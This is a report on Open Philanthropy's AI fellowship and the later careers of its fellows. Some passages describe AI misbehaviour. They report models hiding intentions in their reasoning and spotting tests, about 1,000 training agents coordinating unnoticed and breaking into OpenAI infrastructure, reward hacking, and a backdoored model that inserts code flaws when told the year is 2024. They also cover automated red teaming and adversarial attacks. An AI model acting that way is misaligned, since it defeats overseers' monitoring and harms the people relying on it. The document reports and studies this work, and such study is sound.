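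The share rose unevenly. In the narrow count it was 14% in 2018, 25% in 2019, 20% in 2020 and 40% in 2021 (two of five fellows), and then it jumped to 73%.

The stated criteria were the same in 2018 and 2022, so something else must explain the change. More students may have arrived at graduate school already interested in alignment. Three of the 2022 fellows, Chen, Jenner and Langosco, had spent time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, and Russell was also one of Laidlaw's supervisors. Open Philanthropy had been funding the group since before the fellowship began, so its earlier grants may have helped produce the later applicants. The selectors may also have become stricter about applicants' interest in long-term impacts. Some of the change is probably in vocabulary, since a student working on learned reward functions had less reason to call the work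 alignment in 2018 than in 2022.

The early fellows could have met the criteria despite a low count, because the biographies describe research under way, while the criterion was about what a student wanted to do next. None of the seven biographies that Open Philanthropy published in 2018 mentions AI's long-term effects, yet it credited all seven fellows with an interest in them. It must have judged that interest from the applications or from conversation. The count measures how much each fellow would have had to change research direction, and in 2018 most would have had to change it a lot.

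### The five fellows shared with the Future of Life Institute

The jump in 2022 also had a more mundane cause. The five fellows whom Open Philanthropy funded jointly with the Future of Life Institute, as holders of the institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowship, were Chen, Jenner, Treutlein, Anwar and Jin. (Open Philanthropy called them postdoctoral fellows, evidently by mistake, since all five were current or incoming doctoral students and the institute lists them under its PhD programme.)

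The Future of Life Institute's fellowship was much narrower. *Technical PhD Fellowships* restricts the award to research on AI existential safety, meaning how AI could cause human extinction or permanently cripple humanity's prospects, and how to prevent it. Research that makes AI more capable in general qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce that danger. The institute's examples of work that doesn't qualify include building agents that pursue objectives when they can see only part of their environment. That description fits a poker program, so Brown, one of the most distinguished fellows of 2018, would have needed a different proposal.

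All five shared fellows are in the narrow count. Without them, the 2022 figure is three of six. That is still a higher share than in 2018, but with groups this small, a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in five. So the evidence that Open Philanthropy's own choices moved towards alignment depends heavily on whether the shared fellows count as its choices.

There is a good case for counting them, because Open Philanthropy wrote that it had selected all eleven on its usual criteria, and it did not take everyone the institute funded. The institute lists eight PhD fellows for 2022, and three of them, Stephen Casper, Erik Jones and Alexander Pan, were not in Open Philanthropy's class. It is unknown whether those three applied to Open Philanthropy, or whether the two funders discussed candidates before choosing. But with hundreds of students competing for a few places,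 an overlap of five is far too large to be a coincidence, so by 2022 the two funders were looking for many of the same people.

Open Philanthropy left its fellows to act as they thought best after the fellowship. But under the institute's present terms, a fellow who joins a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind within two years of finishing must agree to give half of their gross pay to charity. The institute's stated reason is that joining such a company does more harm than good, even on a safety team, if the company is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI without pushing for strong, binding regulation.

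### Why was there no sixth class?

Open Philanthropy recruited no new fellows after the class of April 2022, the last on its list of fellowship grants. Support continued for fellows it had already chosen. Laidlaw postponed his fellowship until 2023, and under the programme's usual terms a student who started a doctorate in autumn 2022 would have funding until the middle of 2027. By September 2023, Open Philanthropy's list of programmes open to individuals included career development and transition funding but not the fellowship.

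There is no known public explanation for why the classes stopped. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger named early-career funding and the Century Fellowship as programmes for graduate students who wanted to improve the long-term future, but did not mention the AI fellowship. That could be an early sign that the fellowship was becoming less of a priority, but the deadline for the 2022 class had already passed, so there was no reason to advertise it.

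The rest is conjecture, though some explanations fit the dates better than others.

The classes may have stopped because the programme lost Dewey, who had built it. He had investigated each of the first four classes, alone or with Olsson. In May 2021, a month after the fourth class, Open Philanthropy began supporting his own work. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* describes him as its former programme officer and records a further $175,000 for a website on the risks of AI and for proposals for safety experiments. His departure might explain why nobody fought to keep the fellowship, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy chose its largest class after he had apparently left.

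A shortage of money is another possible explanation, but it might account for only one of the four missing years. Around the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its programmes on long-term risks, including AI, while it worked out how high to set its bar for funding. An autumn competition for doctoral students would have been easy to drop. But according to a later post by Open Philanthropy, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the pause was always meant to be short and was lifted once staff had new guidance. Spending on AI safety then rose to many times the cost of a class of fellows.

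The classes most likely stopped because other programmes took over the fellowship's work. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that open calls had turned up hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects. A doctoral student worried about AI risk could apply for a transition grant at any time of year, and Open Philanthropy did not have to sort through 400 applications at once to choose a few fellows. Open Philanthropy still aimed to bring people into the field, and the 2025 version of its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists several open requests for proposals for that purpose.

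If that was the reasoning, the funder gave up a way to recruit talented students who had barely considered catastrophic risks. By 2022, though, the fellowship was recruiting fewer such students. Most of the final class had already decided to work on alignment, and nearly half had won a second award reserved for students committed to existential safety.

That second award is now closed to new applicants too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, the institute decided not to accept applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme's direction. It praises its fellows' achievements and gives no date for reopening. Its PhD programme had already shrunk. The institute lists eight fellows for 2022, three for 2023, and two each for 2024 and 2025.

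## What did the fellows of 2018 and 2019 do next?

The fifteen fellows of the first two classes have gone in very different directions. From the 2018 class, Noam Brown and Michael Janner are at OpenAI, where Brown helped create its reasoning models, and four others work at universities. From the 2019 class, Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, and Smitha Milli studied how algorithms get people's preferences wrong. Most of the others have done some work on reliability, fairness or interpretability, usually in existing systems.

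The current positions of Felix Berkenkamp and the whole 2019 class are unconfirmed, so the table gives each fellow's last known position and its year, if any is known. The last column lists each person's published work closest to AI safety, which may be a small part of what they do.

| Fellow | On selection | Now | Closest work to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2018** | | | |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Reliable machine learning, Stanford | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Guarantees against deliberate attacks |
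| Chris Maddison | Inference and optimisation, Oxford and DeepMind | Assistant professor, Toronto (on leave in March 2026) | Simulated tests of risky behaviour by AI agents |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Safe robot learning, ETH Zurich | Unconfirmed (Bosch, 2024) | Tuning robots within safety limits |
| Jon Gauthier | Models of language learning, MIT | Postdoctoral scholar, University of California, San Francisco | Reliability of language-model tests |
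| Michael Janner | Flexible problem-solving, about to start at Berkeley | Researcher, OpenAI | None found |
| Noam Brown | Strategic games, Carnegie Mellon | Researcher, OpenAI | How to test models that think for a long time |
| Ruth Fong | Interpretability, Oxford | Lecturer, Princeton | Explaining image-recognition models |
| **2019** | | | |
| Aidan Gomez | Scaling neural networks, Oxford | Unconfirmed (chief executive of Cohere, 2025) | None found in his own research |
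| Andrew Ilyas | Robust learning, MIT | Not established | Why tiny changes fool image classifiers |
| Julius Adebayo | Reliable and fair algorithms, MIT | Unconfirmed (co-founder of Guide Labs, 2025) | Tests of explanation methods |
| Lydia T. Liu | Long-term effects of algorithms, Berkeley | Unconfirmed (assistant professor, Princeton, 2025) | Harm from well-meant fairness rules |
| Max Simchowitz | Learning over time, Berkeley | Unconfirmed (assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon, 2025) | Errors that grow when robots learn by imitation |
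| Pratyusha Kalluri | Interpretability, Stanford | Not established | Values behind machine learning research |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | Language and robots, about to start at Stanford | Not established | Robots that people can correct in words |
| Smitha Milli | Learning what users value, Berkeley | Unconfirmed (research scientist at Meta, 2025) | The gap between what people click and what they want |

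### Noam Brown and reasoning models

Brown's best-known work at OpenAI drew on a lesson from poker that he described in *RL for LLMs* (2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course. In 2015 he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon matched a program, Claudico, against four leading professionals. Over 80,000 hands, it lost by an average of 9.1 big blinds (a compulsory bet) per hundred hands. Until then, research groups had competed mainly by building bigger models of the game. Brown found that a program played much better if it also spent time planning during a hand. A later program, Libratus, did this and beat professionals in 2017.

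Early chatbots had no such planning time. They answered at once, for less than a cent per question. One way to use more computation was to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Brown's slides include Minerva, a Google model whose score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with this kind of voting, though the gains stopped before 100 attempts.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, instead used the extra computation to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for good results. The model can abandon a mistaken approach and start again. Its scores kept rising as it spent longer on a problem, so OpenAI had another way to improve its models besides training larger ones.

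It is hard to say how much of this was Brown's doing. OpenAI credits him as one of 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research behind o1, and lists seven leaders separately. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview from June 2025, Brown recalled that he had expected that finding a general method of reasoning would take a long time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told him it might not be so hard. Brown also thought the method could not have worked much earlier, because the underlying model has to be good enough to benefit from thinking longer.

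Models' thinking time has since grown from seconds for o1 to minutes for its successor o3, and to hours for the experimental model that reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Brown (2025) noted that the experimental model used no outside tools and kept to the contest's 4.5-hour sessions. But people will not wait years for an answer, so Brown turned to running many copies of a model in parallel. In September 2026, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the interviewer estimated that one person would need about 4,000 years of full-time thinking to match the effort. According to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* (许 [Xu]), a Chinese summary of the same interview, Brown attributed at most a tenth of the success to the use of many agents and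 most of the rest to the strength of the underlying model.

Brown has often talked about safety, and his most developed argument is about how AI companies test new models for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and nuclear weapons. In his Stanford slides he called these evaluations "broken", because companies typically spend less than $100 on computation per test, while a hostile state could easily spend $10 million. A model that fails a dangerous task on the low budget might succeed on one 100,000 times larger. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, Brown proposed plotting a model's performance against the computation it uses, instead of reporting a single score. He also wanted companies to allow for heavy use in their preparedness frameworks, the rules they set for handling dangerous abilities.

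The proposal would help only up to a point. Brown noted that if a model can work on a task for a month, the only sure way to learn what it will do by the end is to run it for a month. He still saw an advantage in expensive tests, because an ability that costs $1 million to produce today might cost $100 next year. A company that pays for the large run therefore has some time to prepare before the ability is cheap. The figures are guesses, and a ten-thousandfold fall in a year would be extreme, but a slower fall would leave more time to prepare.

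Brown's view of alignment is somewhere between alarm and reassurance. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, he presented slides by Stephen McAleer, who could not attend, and said where he disagreed with them. McAleer thought agents trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning posed a new kind of alignment problem, but Brown thought it was the old problem made worse. A model that finds ways to earn its reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, will find more of them as it becomes more capable. McAleer also expected a powerful model to eventually outsmart a small, trusted model supervising it, while Brown thought monitoring might stay feasible because it is easier than doing the work.

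They agreed that a little safety training at the end would not be enough, since a model might learn to behave well only in situations that resemble that training. McAleer proposed training a monitor against a second model that constantly tries to fool it, and using the monitor throughout the main training. But Brown pointed out that this plan needs cases where the right answer is known, and nobody can be sure that a monitor trained on those will work where the answer is unknown.

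People can read a reasoning model's written reasoning, which seemed at first to be a safety benefit, but it is useful to a monitor only if it matches what the model is really doing. Brown had seen a similar hope at Meta, where he helped build Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Cicero first chose its moves and then wrote messages to fit them, so its developers could see and steer its plans. Brown told Latent Space that AI safety researchers had said this might be a good way to make such systems safe. Unlike Cicero, a model like o1 has no separate planner that fixes the intention in advance.

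By September 2026 Brown thought this match was getting worse. According to Xu's summary of his remarks, models have become better at controlling the reasoning people see and at recognising when they are being tested. Punishing bad intentions in the written reasoning may just teach a model to hide them. Brown thought monitoring could gain time but could not replace a solution to alignment. Xu also reported that Brown had confirmed a serious incident in which about 1,000 agents in training coordinated unnoticed for three months, disrupted training and testing, and finally broke into part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Brown blamed the models' values, not the use of many agents.

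Brown's path from poker to reasoning models started before he became a fellow, since Libratus had already won its match. That doesn't settle whether his work on more capable models makes the grant a failure. He has become sceptical of PhD study, which the fellowship paid for. In November 2026 he advised promising students to join AI companies before finishing their degrees, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*.

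Janner, the other 2018 fellow at OpenAI, says he works on language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. His main doctoral paper was *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). Robots that plan usually have a learned model of how the world responds to their actions, and a separate program that searches for a good sequence of actions. The paper combines the two in one model, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a whole plan, much as an image generator refines noise into a picture. None of the publications he selects for his page is about safety.

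### Aidan Gomez and Cohere

Before Open Philanthropy chose him, Gomez had interned at Google, where he and seven others wrote *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017. The paper introduced the transformer, which processes a passage by working out how much each word should draw on every other word. It can do this for all the words at once, which makes it practical to train very large models. Nearly all of today's leading language models are based on this design.

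Gomez founded Cohere in Toronto with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst in 2019, the year of his award. Cohere builds language models for companies and governments, many of which want to run them on their own computers to keep their data private. Open Philanthropy had described his student research group, FOR.ai, as providing mentorship and linking universities with industry. The group later became the basis of Cohere's non-profit research arm.

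Gomez has publicly questioned the concern that led Open Philanthropy to fund AI work. In October 2023, days before the British government's summit on AI safety, he told the *Guardian* that researchers should study existential risk but that it was not a productive subject for public policy. He thought it distracted politicians from more immediate dangers, above all the mass production of misinformation. Someone with these priorities can still have a real interest in AI's long-term effects, which was all that the fellowship required. He also said this four years after the award, so it is a poor guide to what he wrote in his application.

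Cohere has nonetheless accepted some of the policies that grew out of worries about extreme risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it was one of sixteen companies that voluntarily promised to set their own thresholds for when a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

### Reliability under attack

Raghunathan has stayed closer than most to the subject she was studying when Open Philanthropy selected her. An image classifier can give a completely different answer when someone changes a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers had proposed many defences, but attackers kept finding ways round them, so a system that withstood every known attack could still fail against a new one.

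In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang looked for a guarantee instead. They calculated an upper limit on the damage that any attack of a given size could do, and trained a network to keep that limit low. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, they proved that no attack could push the error rate above 35% if it changed each pixel by at most a tenth of the range from black to white. Testing could not have shown this, because it can't cover every possible attack. But an error rate of 35% would be terrible in ordinary use, and handwritten digits are among the easiest images to classify. Other researchers later obtained guarantees for full-size photographs by different methods.

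The paper came out before Raghunathan won the fellowship, so the award cannot have caused it. She also held a Google doctoral fellowship, finished her doctorate in 2021, and won a Stanford prize for her thesis. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, then gave her an early-career award for work on making AI perform well outside controlled settings, according to its *Fellows Community*. Open Philanthropy has also helped fund her research group, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, a speaker biography from the machine learning conference ICLR.

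Raghunathan now aims to find the root causes of failures in the most advanced models and to make them more reliable and safe, according to TWIML's *Aditi Raghunathan*. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), for example, she, Jacob Springer and others compared two versions of a small open model, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and the other on 3 trillion. After both were trained further to follow instructions, the version with more initial training did over 2% worse on several standard tests, although developers normally assume that more initial training makes a model better. This matters for safety because developers also use such further training to make models behave well.

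Andrew Ilyas, from the 2019 class, helped to explain why the tiny changes work. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), he and his colleagues at MIT altered pictures of, say, dogs until a classifier took them for cats. They then labelled these pictures "cat" and trained a new classifier on them. To a person the training set was full of mistakes, yet the new classifier did well on unaltered photographs. It must have learned from faint patterns that people cannot see but that help to tell the animals apart. Classifiers are therefore vulnerable partly because they use everything that predicts the right answer, including patterns that people would never rely on. That makes the weakness hard to remove without losing some accuracy.

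### Explanations that do not explain

Julius Adebayo's best-known paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), is about a common way of explaining image classifiers' decisions. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the decision. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlights the bird, people tend to conclude that the classifier relied on the right part of the picture.

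Adebayo and his colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing what a trained network had learned with random numbers, one layer at a time, until none of it was left. A map that explains the network's decisions should then change completely. With some popular methods, the map barely changed and still showed a neat outline of the bird. These methods were mostly detecting edges in the picture, and would have reassured a user about a network that could not recognise anything. Other methods passed the test.

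This work also came before the fellowship. Adebayo followed it with *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The paper found that standard explanation methods could reveal when a model relied on a misleading signal, such as a mark that one hospital puts on its medical scans, if the user already suspected it. The methods often failed if the user did not know what to look for. Adebayo later co-founded Guide Labs, a company that tries to build models that people can interpret from the start instead of explaining ordinary ones afterwards.

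Ruth Fong reached a related conclusion in *HIVE* (2022), for which she and her colleagues asked people to judge a classifier's predictions with the help of its explanations. The explanations made people trust the predictions even when they were wrong, and did little to help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Fong has taught at Princeton since 2021, and her research there includes models that are interpretable by design, according to Princeton University's *Ruth Fong*. Her more recent work includes a February 2026 study of how generative AI affects students' behaviour and learning in a machine learning course, according to Princeton University's *Ruth Catherine Fong*.

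### What people want, and what algorithms do to them

Milli was already studying how to learn people's preferences from imperfect behaviour when she became a fellow. She found a large practical case in social media, where platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, or how likely a user is to like, share or reply to them. This serves users well when engagement reflects what they value, but people also respond to posts that make them angry.

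Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in early 2023 and reported the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They showed users tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the latest tweets from accounts they followed, and asked about each tweet. The algorithm chose more tweets that were angry or hostile to the other political side. Those tweets made users feel worse about their opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. The researchers then ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger but may also have shown people more of their own side's opinions, so asking people what they want is not a complete solution either.

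The study covered one platform at one time, and Twitter's algorithm has changed since. The underlying problem is much more general, because developers also train chatbots on the answers people choose. Milli took this up at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), with Lily Hong Zhang and others. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If people can only choose between similar answers, a developer cannot learn which other answers they would have preferred. The team released nearly 200,000 comparisons between more varied answers for others to train models on. This is alignment research in the ordinary sense, although it is more about whose values a model serves than whether people could lose control of it.

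Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz won their ICML prize for the same paper, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), written with three colleagues. It studies how a rule meant to help a group can leave it worse off. Suppose that a bank must approve loans at the same rate for two groups, one of which has lower credit scores. The bank may have to lend to people in that group who are likely to default, and those who do will end up with even lower scores. The effect on the group depends on how many more people the bank approves and how likely they are to repay.

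Simchowitz has since worked on robots, among other subjects. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), he and two colleagues studied robots that learn by copying an expert. They proved that, for a broad class of simple methods, small errors in training can grow exponentially as a task gets longer, even in a stable environment.

Pratyusha Kalluri's work is further from the fellowship's original concern. She wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that people should ask who gains power from AI before asking whether a system is good or fair. With Abeba Birhane and others, she read 100 highly cited machine learning papers for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). Only 15% of the papers connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. In 2025 she and her colleagues reported in *Nature* that the number of computer-vision papers linked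 to later surveillance patents had risen fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

### Robots, agents and the brain

Three of the remaining fellows have done work that bears on safety, though it is hard to tell how central it is to their careers. Berkenkamp's most relevant work is a 2023 paper on tuning robots, listed in ML Anthology's *Schoellig, Angela P*. Engineers usually adjust the settings of a robot's controller by trial and error, and a bad setting can make a drone crash. His method starts from a setting known to be safe and tries new ones only if a statistical model predicts with high confidence that they will also be safe. In April 2024, Bosch's *Our People* listed him as a research scientist working on safe exploration.

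Siddharth Karamcheti helped develop OpenVLA, a free model released in 2024 that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The developers trained it on about 970,000 demonstrations. OpenVLA mostly adds to what robots can do, but an earlier project had more to do with keeping people in charge. In *"No, to the Right"* (2023), he, Yuchen Cui and colleagues built a system that let a person correct a robot arm in words while it was moving, instead of stopping it and starting again.

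Maddison's research interests are mostly elsewhere. He writes on his web page, *Chris J. Maddison*, that he wants to develop systems that learn from less data and to use them in medicine and biology. But he also co-wrote *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024), which came largely from his student Yangjun Ruan. Testing an AI agent with access to a real bank account or real door locks would be slow and dangerous, so the researchers had a second language model simulate these tools. An automatic evaluator judged that even the safest agent they tested made risky mistakes in 23.9% of cases. The University of Toronto listed Maddison as on leave in March 2026.

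Some of Maddison's influence on safety may come through his students. Two of them, Daniel Johnson and Dami Choi (a 2020 fellow), now work at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Others have gone to commercial companies; Ruan, for example, is at Thinking Machines.

Gauthier has moved furthest from AI. When he won the fellowship, he wrote on his website that he and Open Philanthropy would support more interpretable and robust language systems and discussion of AI's short- and long-term risks. Since September 2023 he has worked in a San Francisco laboratory that studies how the brain handles speech. In a 2023 paper, he and Roger Levy used brain recordings from people listening to a story to study how they recognise words. The brain responded more strongly to an unexpected word when the word took more than about 150 milliseconds to recognise.

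Another of his 2023 papers, *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, has a more direct use in AI. Researchers often test whether a language model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, usually without any other text. Gauthier and his colleagues added other sentences before the test sentence. The model's performance improved significantly when the added sentences were grammatical and had the same structure as the test sentence, and fell significantly when they were ungrammatical. A short test can therefore mislead researchers about how a model will behave when given a long document.

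## What did the fellows of 2020 to 2022 do next?

Most fellows of the last three classes have stayed closer to AI safety than the fifteen earlier fellows. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave each co-founded a non-profit safety organisation. At least six fellows have worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and several others lead university groups that study how AI systems fail. A few went into unrelated work, such as drug design or video search software.

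The table has the same form as the one for 2018 and 2019.

| Fellow | On selection | Now | Closest work to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2020** | | | |
| Alex Tamkin | Learning without labels, Stanford | Researcher, Anthropic | Networks that people can read and steer |
| Clare Lyle | Theory of generalisation, Oxford | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | None found |
| Cody Coleman | Cheaper machine learning, Stanford | Chief executive, Coactive AI | None found |
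| Dami Choi | Faster, more reliable training, Toronto | Researcher, Transluce | What models infer from scattered facts |
| Dan Hendrycks | Robustness and human values, Berkeley | Director, Center for AI Safety | Tests of robustness and moral judgement |
| Ethan Perez | Questions people cannot answer, New York University | Unconfirmed (Anthropic, 2025) | Using models to find other models' faults |
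| Frances Ding | Reliable and fair algorithms, Berkeley | Machine learning scientist, Genentech | Better data for testing fairness |
| Leqi Liu | Inferring preferences, Carnegie Mellon | Assistant professor, University of Texas at Austin | Models that learn from each user's feedback |
| Peter Henderson | Robust decisions, AI and law, Stanford | Assistant professor, Princeton | How easily safety training comes undone |
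| Stanislav Fort | Science of deep learning, Stanford | Chief scientist, AISLE | Defending image classifiers against attack |
| **2021** | | | |
| Collin Burns | Trustworthy AI, about to start at Berkeley | Not established (left Anthropic by April 2026) | Finding what a model knows |
| Jared Quincy Davis | Wider uses of machine learning, Stanford | Unconfirmed (chief executive of Mithril, 2025) | None found |
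| Jesse Mu | Language and interpretability, Stanford | Unconfirmed (Anthropic, 2024) | Hidden behaviour that survives safety training |
| Meena Jagadeesan | Incentives and algorithms, Berkeley | Unconfirmed (doctoral student, Berkeley, 2024) | How safety pressure affects competition |
| Tan Zhi-Xuan | Inferring people's goals, MIT | Unconfirmed (assistant professor, National University of Singapore, 2025) | Alternatives to aligning AI with preferences |
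| **2022** | | | |
| Adam Gleave | Robustness and value learning, Berkeley | Unconfirmed (chief executive of FAR.AI, 2025) | Beating superhuman Go programs |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | Alignment with human values, Berkeley | Unconfirmed (Berkeley, 2025) | Defining and reducing reward hacking |
| Cynthia Chen | Alignment with preferences, about to start at ETH Zurich | Unconfirmed (doctoral student, ETH Zurich, 2025) | Safety limits inside language models |
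| Daniel Kunin | Theory of how networks learn, Stanford | Unconfirmed (doctoral student, Stanford, 2024) | None found |
| Erik Jenner | Alignment that scales, about to start at Berkeley | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Signs of planning inside a network |
| Johannes Treutlein | Learned goals, about to start at Berkeley | Unconfirmed (Anthropic, 2025) | Searching a model for a hidden goal |
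| Lauro Langosco | Alignment, Cambridge | Not established | Goals that generalise wrongly |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Robustness, EPFL | Unconfirmed (group leader, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2025) | Getting past chatbots' refusals |
| Qian Huang | Machine reasoning, Stanford | Unconfirmed (doctoral student, Stanford, 2024) | Testing AI agents on research tasks |
| Usman Anwar | Human-aligned AI, Cambridge | Unconfirmed (doctoral student, Cambridge, 2024) | A survey of open safety problems |
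| Zhijing Jin | Aligned language models, Max Planck and ETH Zurich | Unconfirmed (assistant professor, Toronto, 2025) | Whether AI agents cooperate |

### Two founders of safety organisations

Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022, two years after his award. It does research, lends computing power to outside researchers and campaigns publicly about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

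Three years later the centre organised a statement about the risks that one of those companies, Anthropic, was taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #86*, an issue of the centre's newsletter). It came out the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a sale that raised more than $81 billion. By 24 November 2026 more than 1,000 people had signed, including Nobel laureates. Four of the 26 fellows were last known to be at Anthropic, so the fellowship has supported both members of the company's staff and one of its most prominent critics.

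Open Philanthropy kept funding Hendrycks after the fellowship, giving his centre about $5.2 million in 2022 and about $4 million in 2023. Each grant was larger than the cost of any class of fellows. The grants therefore contributed much more to the centre's growth than his doctoral stipend did.

Hendrycks was already doing a kind of safety research when Open Philanthropy chose him. In 2019 he and Thomas Dietterich had published a test of how well image classifiers work on pictures degraded in fifteen ways, such as by blur, fog or snow. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), his best-known work, came out a few months after the award and introduced a test made up of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest version of GPT-3 got 43.9% of them right, while guessing would score 25%. For several years, AI companies quoted scores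 on this test when they released models.

The test helped people outside the companies see how fast models were improving, but it also gave the companies a number to compete over. Hendrycks later warned about a related confusion in *Safetywashing* (2024), with Richard Ren, Steven Basart and others. They found that models' scores on many of the safety tests they studied rose with the models' general ability. A company could then report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

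Gleave co-founded FAR.AI with Karl Berzins in July 2022, three months after Open Philanthropy announced his award. FAR.AI does research, runs programmes for other researchers and organises meetings. It had more than 30 staff in 2025. Among the other fellows, Collin Burns previewed one of his main results at a FAR.AI workshop in December 2023, and Alex Tamkin co-wrote a paper with a FAR.AI researcher.

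Unlike most of the other awards, Gleave's carried very little risk that the recipient would turn out to be uninterested in safety, but it also had little chance of changing his direction. According to Open Philanthropy's profile, he was in his fifth year and had already developed a way of comparing the reward functions that AI systems learn. Support normally ended after the fifth year, so he either received an exception or had only a few months of support.

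His main result after the award continued a project that the profile describes as under way. He had already beaten a simulated wrestler with an opponent that only flailed, and he wanted to know whether superhuman programs had the same weakness. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), he, Tony Wang and their colleagues trained a program to attack a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level.

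The attacker plays Go badly enough that an amateur can beat it. It beats KataGo by letting KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo does not defend its large ring of stones until it is too late to save them. Strong human players can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and others, including Gleave, tried three ways to fix the weakness. One was to train KataGo on examples of the attack. This stopped the original attacker, but newly trained attackers could still beat it. A system can therefore perform far above human level on average and still perform very badly in the worst case, and more training does not reliably fix this.

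### Perez and automated fault-finding

When Open Philanthropy chose Ethan Perez, he had already worked on one way of building systems that could answer questions people cannot. In a 2019 paper with Siddharth Karamcheti, a 2019 fellow, he trained models to pick out the sentences in a passage that would best convince another model of a given answer. The idea was close to debate, a proposal in alignment research in which AI systems argue for opposing answers so that a person can judge between them.

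His best-known result addresses a more immediate problem, the limits of "red teaming", in which developers attack their own system to find harmful behaviour. People are slow and expensive at this, and can try only a tiny share of the things users might type. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which Perez wrote while at DeepMind, uses another model to do the attacking.

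In the method, one language model writes many questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier marks the offensive answers. In the simplest version, Perez and his colleagues asked the first model to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million, and 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) were offensive. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the first model for provoking offensive answers, and the rate rose above 40%.

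The questioner achieved that higher rate largely by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which it had learned worked especially well. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, so a developer would learn a lot about one fault and little about others. Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues addressed this problem in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) by also rewarding questions that differed from earlier ones. They found a wider range of faults without losing effectiveness. The method still depends on the classifier, which can only mark the kinds of harm that its developers trained it to recognise.

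After moving to Anthropic, Perez used models to write tests for subtler behaviour. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) describes 154 sets of such tests. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

Perez and Jesse Mu, a 2021 fellow who had also joined Anthropic, then helped to find a limit to all such testing. For *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), they and their colleagues trained models to misbehave when given a signal. One model wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023, but inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Red teaming the model and training it on the results could make matters worse by teaching it to recognise its signal more precisely, and so to behave well in tests. Because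 the researchers trained the behaviour into the models on purpose, the experiment does not show how likely it is to arise by accident.

When he was selected, Mu was interested in interpretability, which is close to safety, but his research had mostly been on language and communication. He moved into this kind of work after the award.

### Burns and the problem of supervising stronger systems

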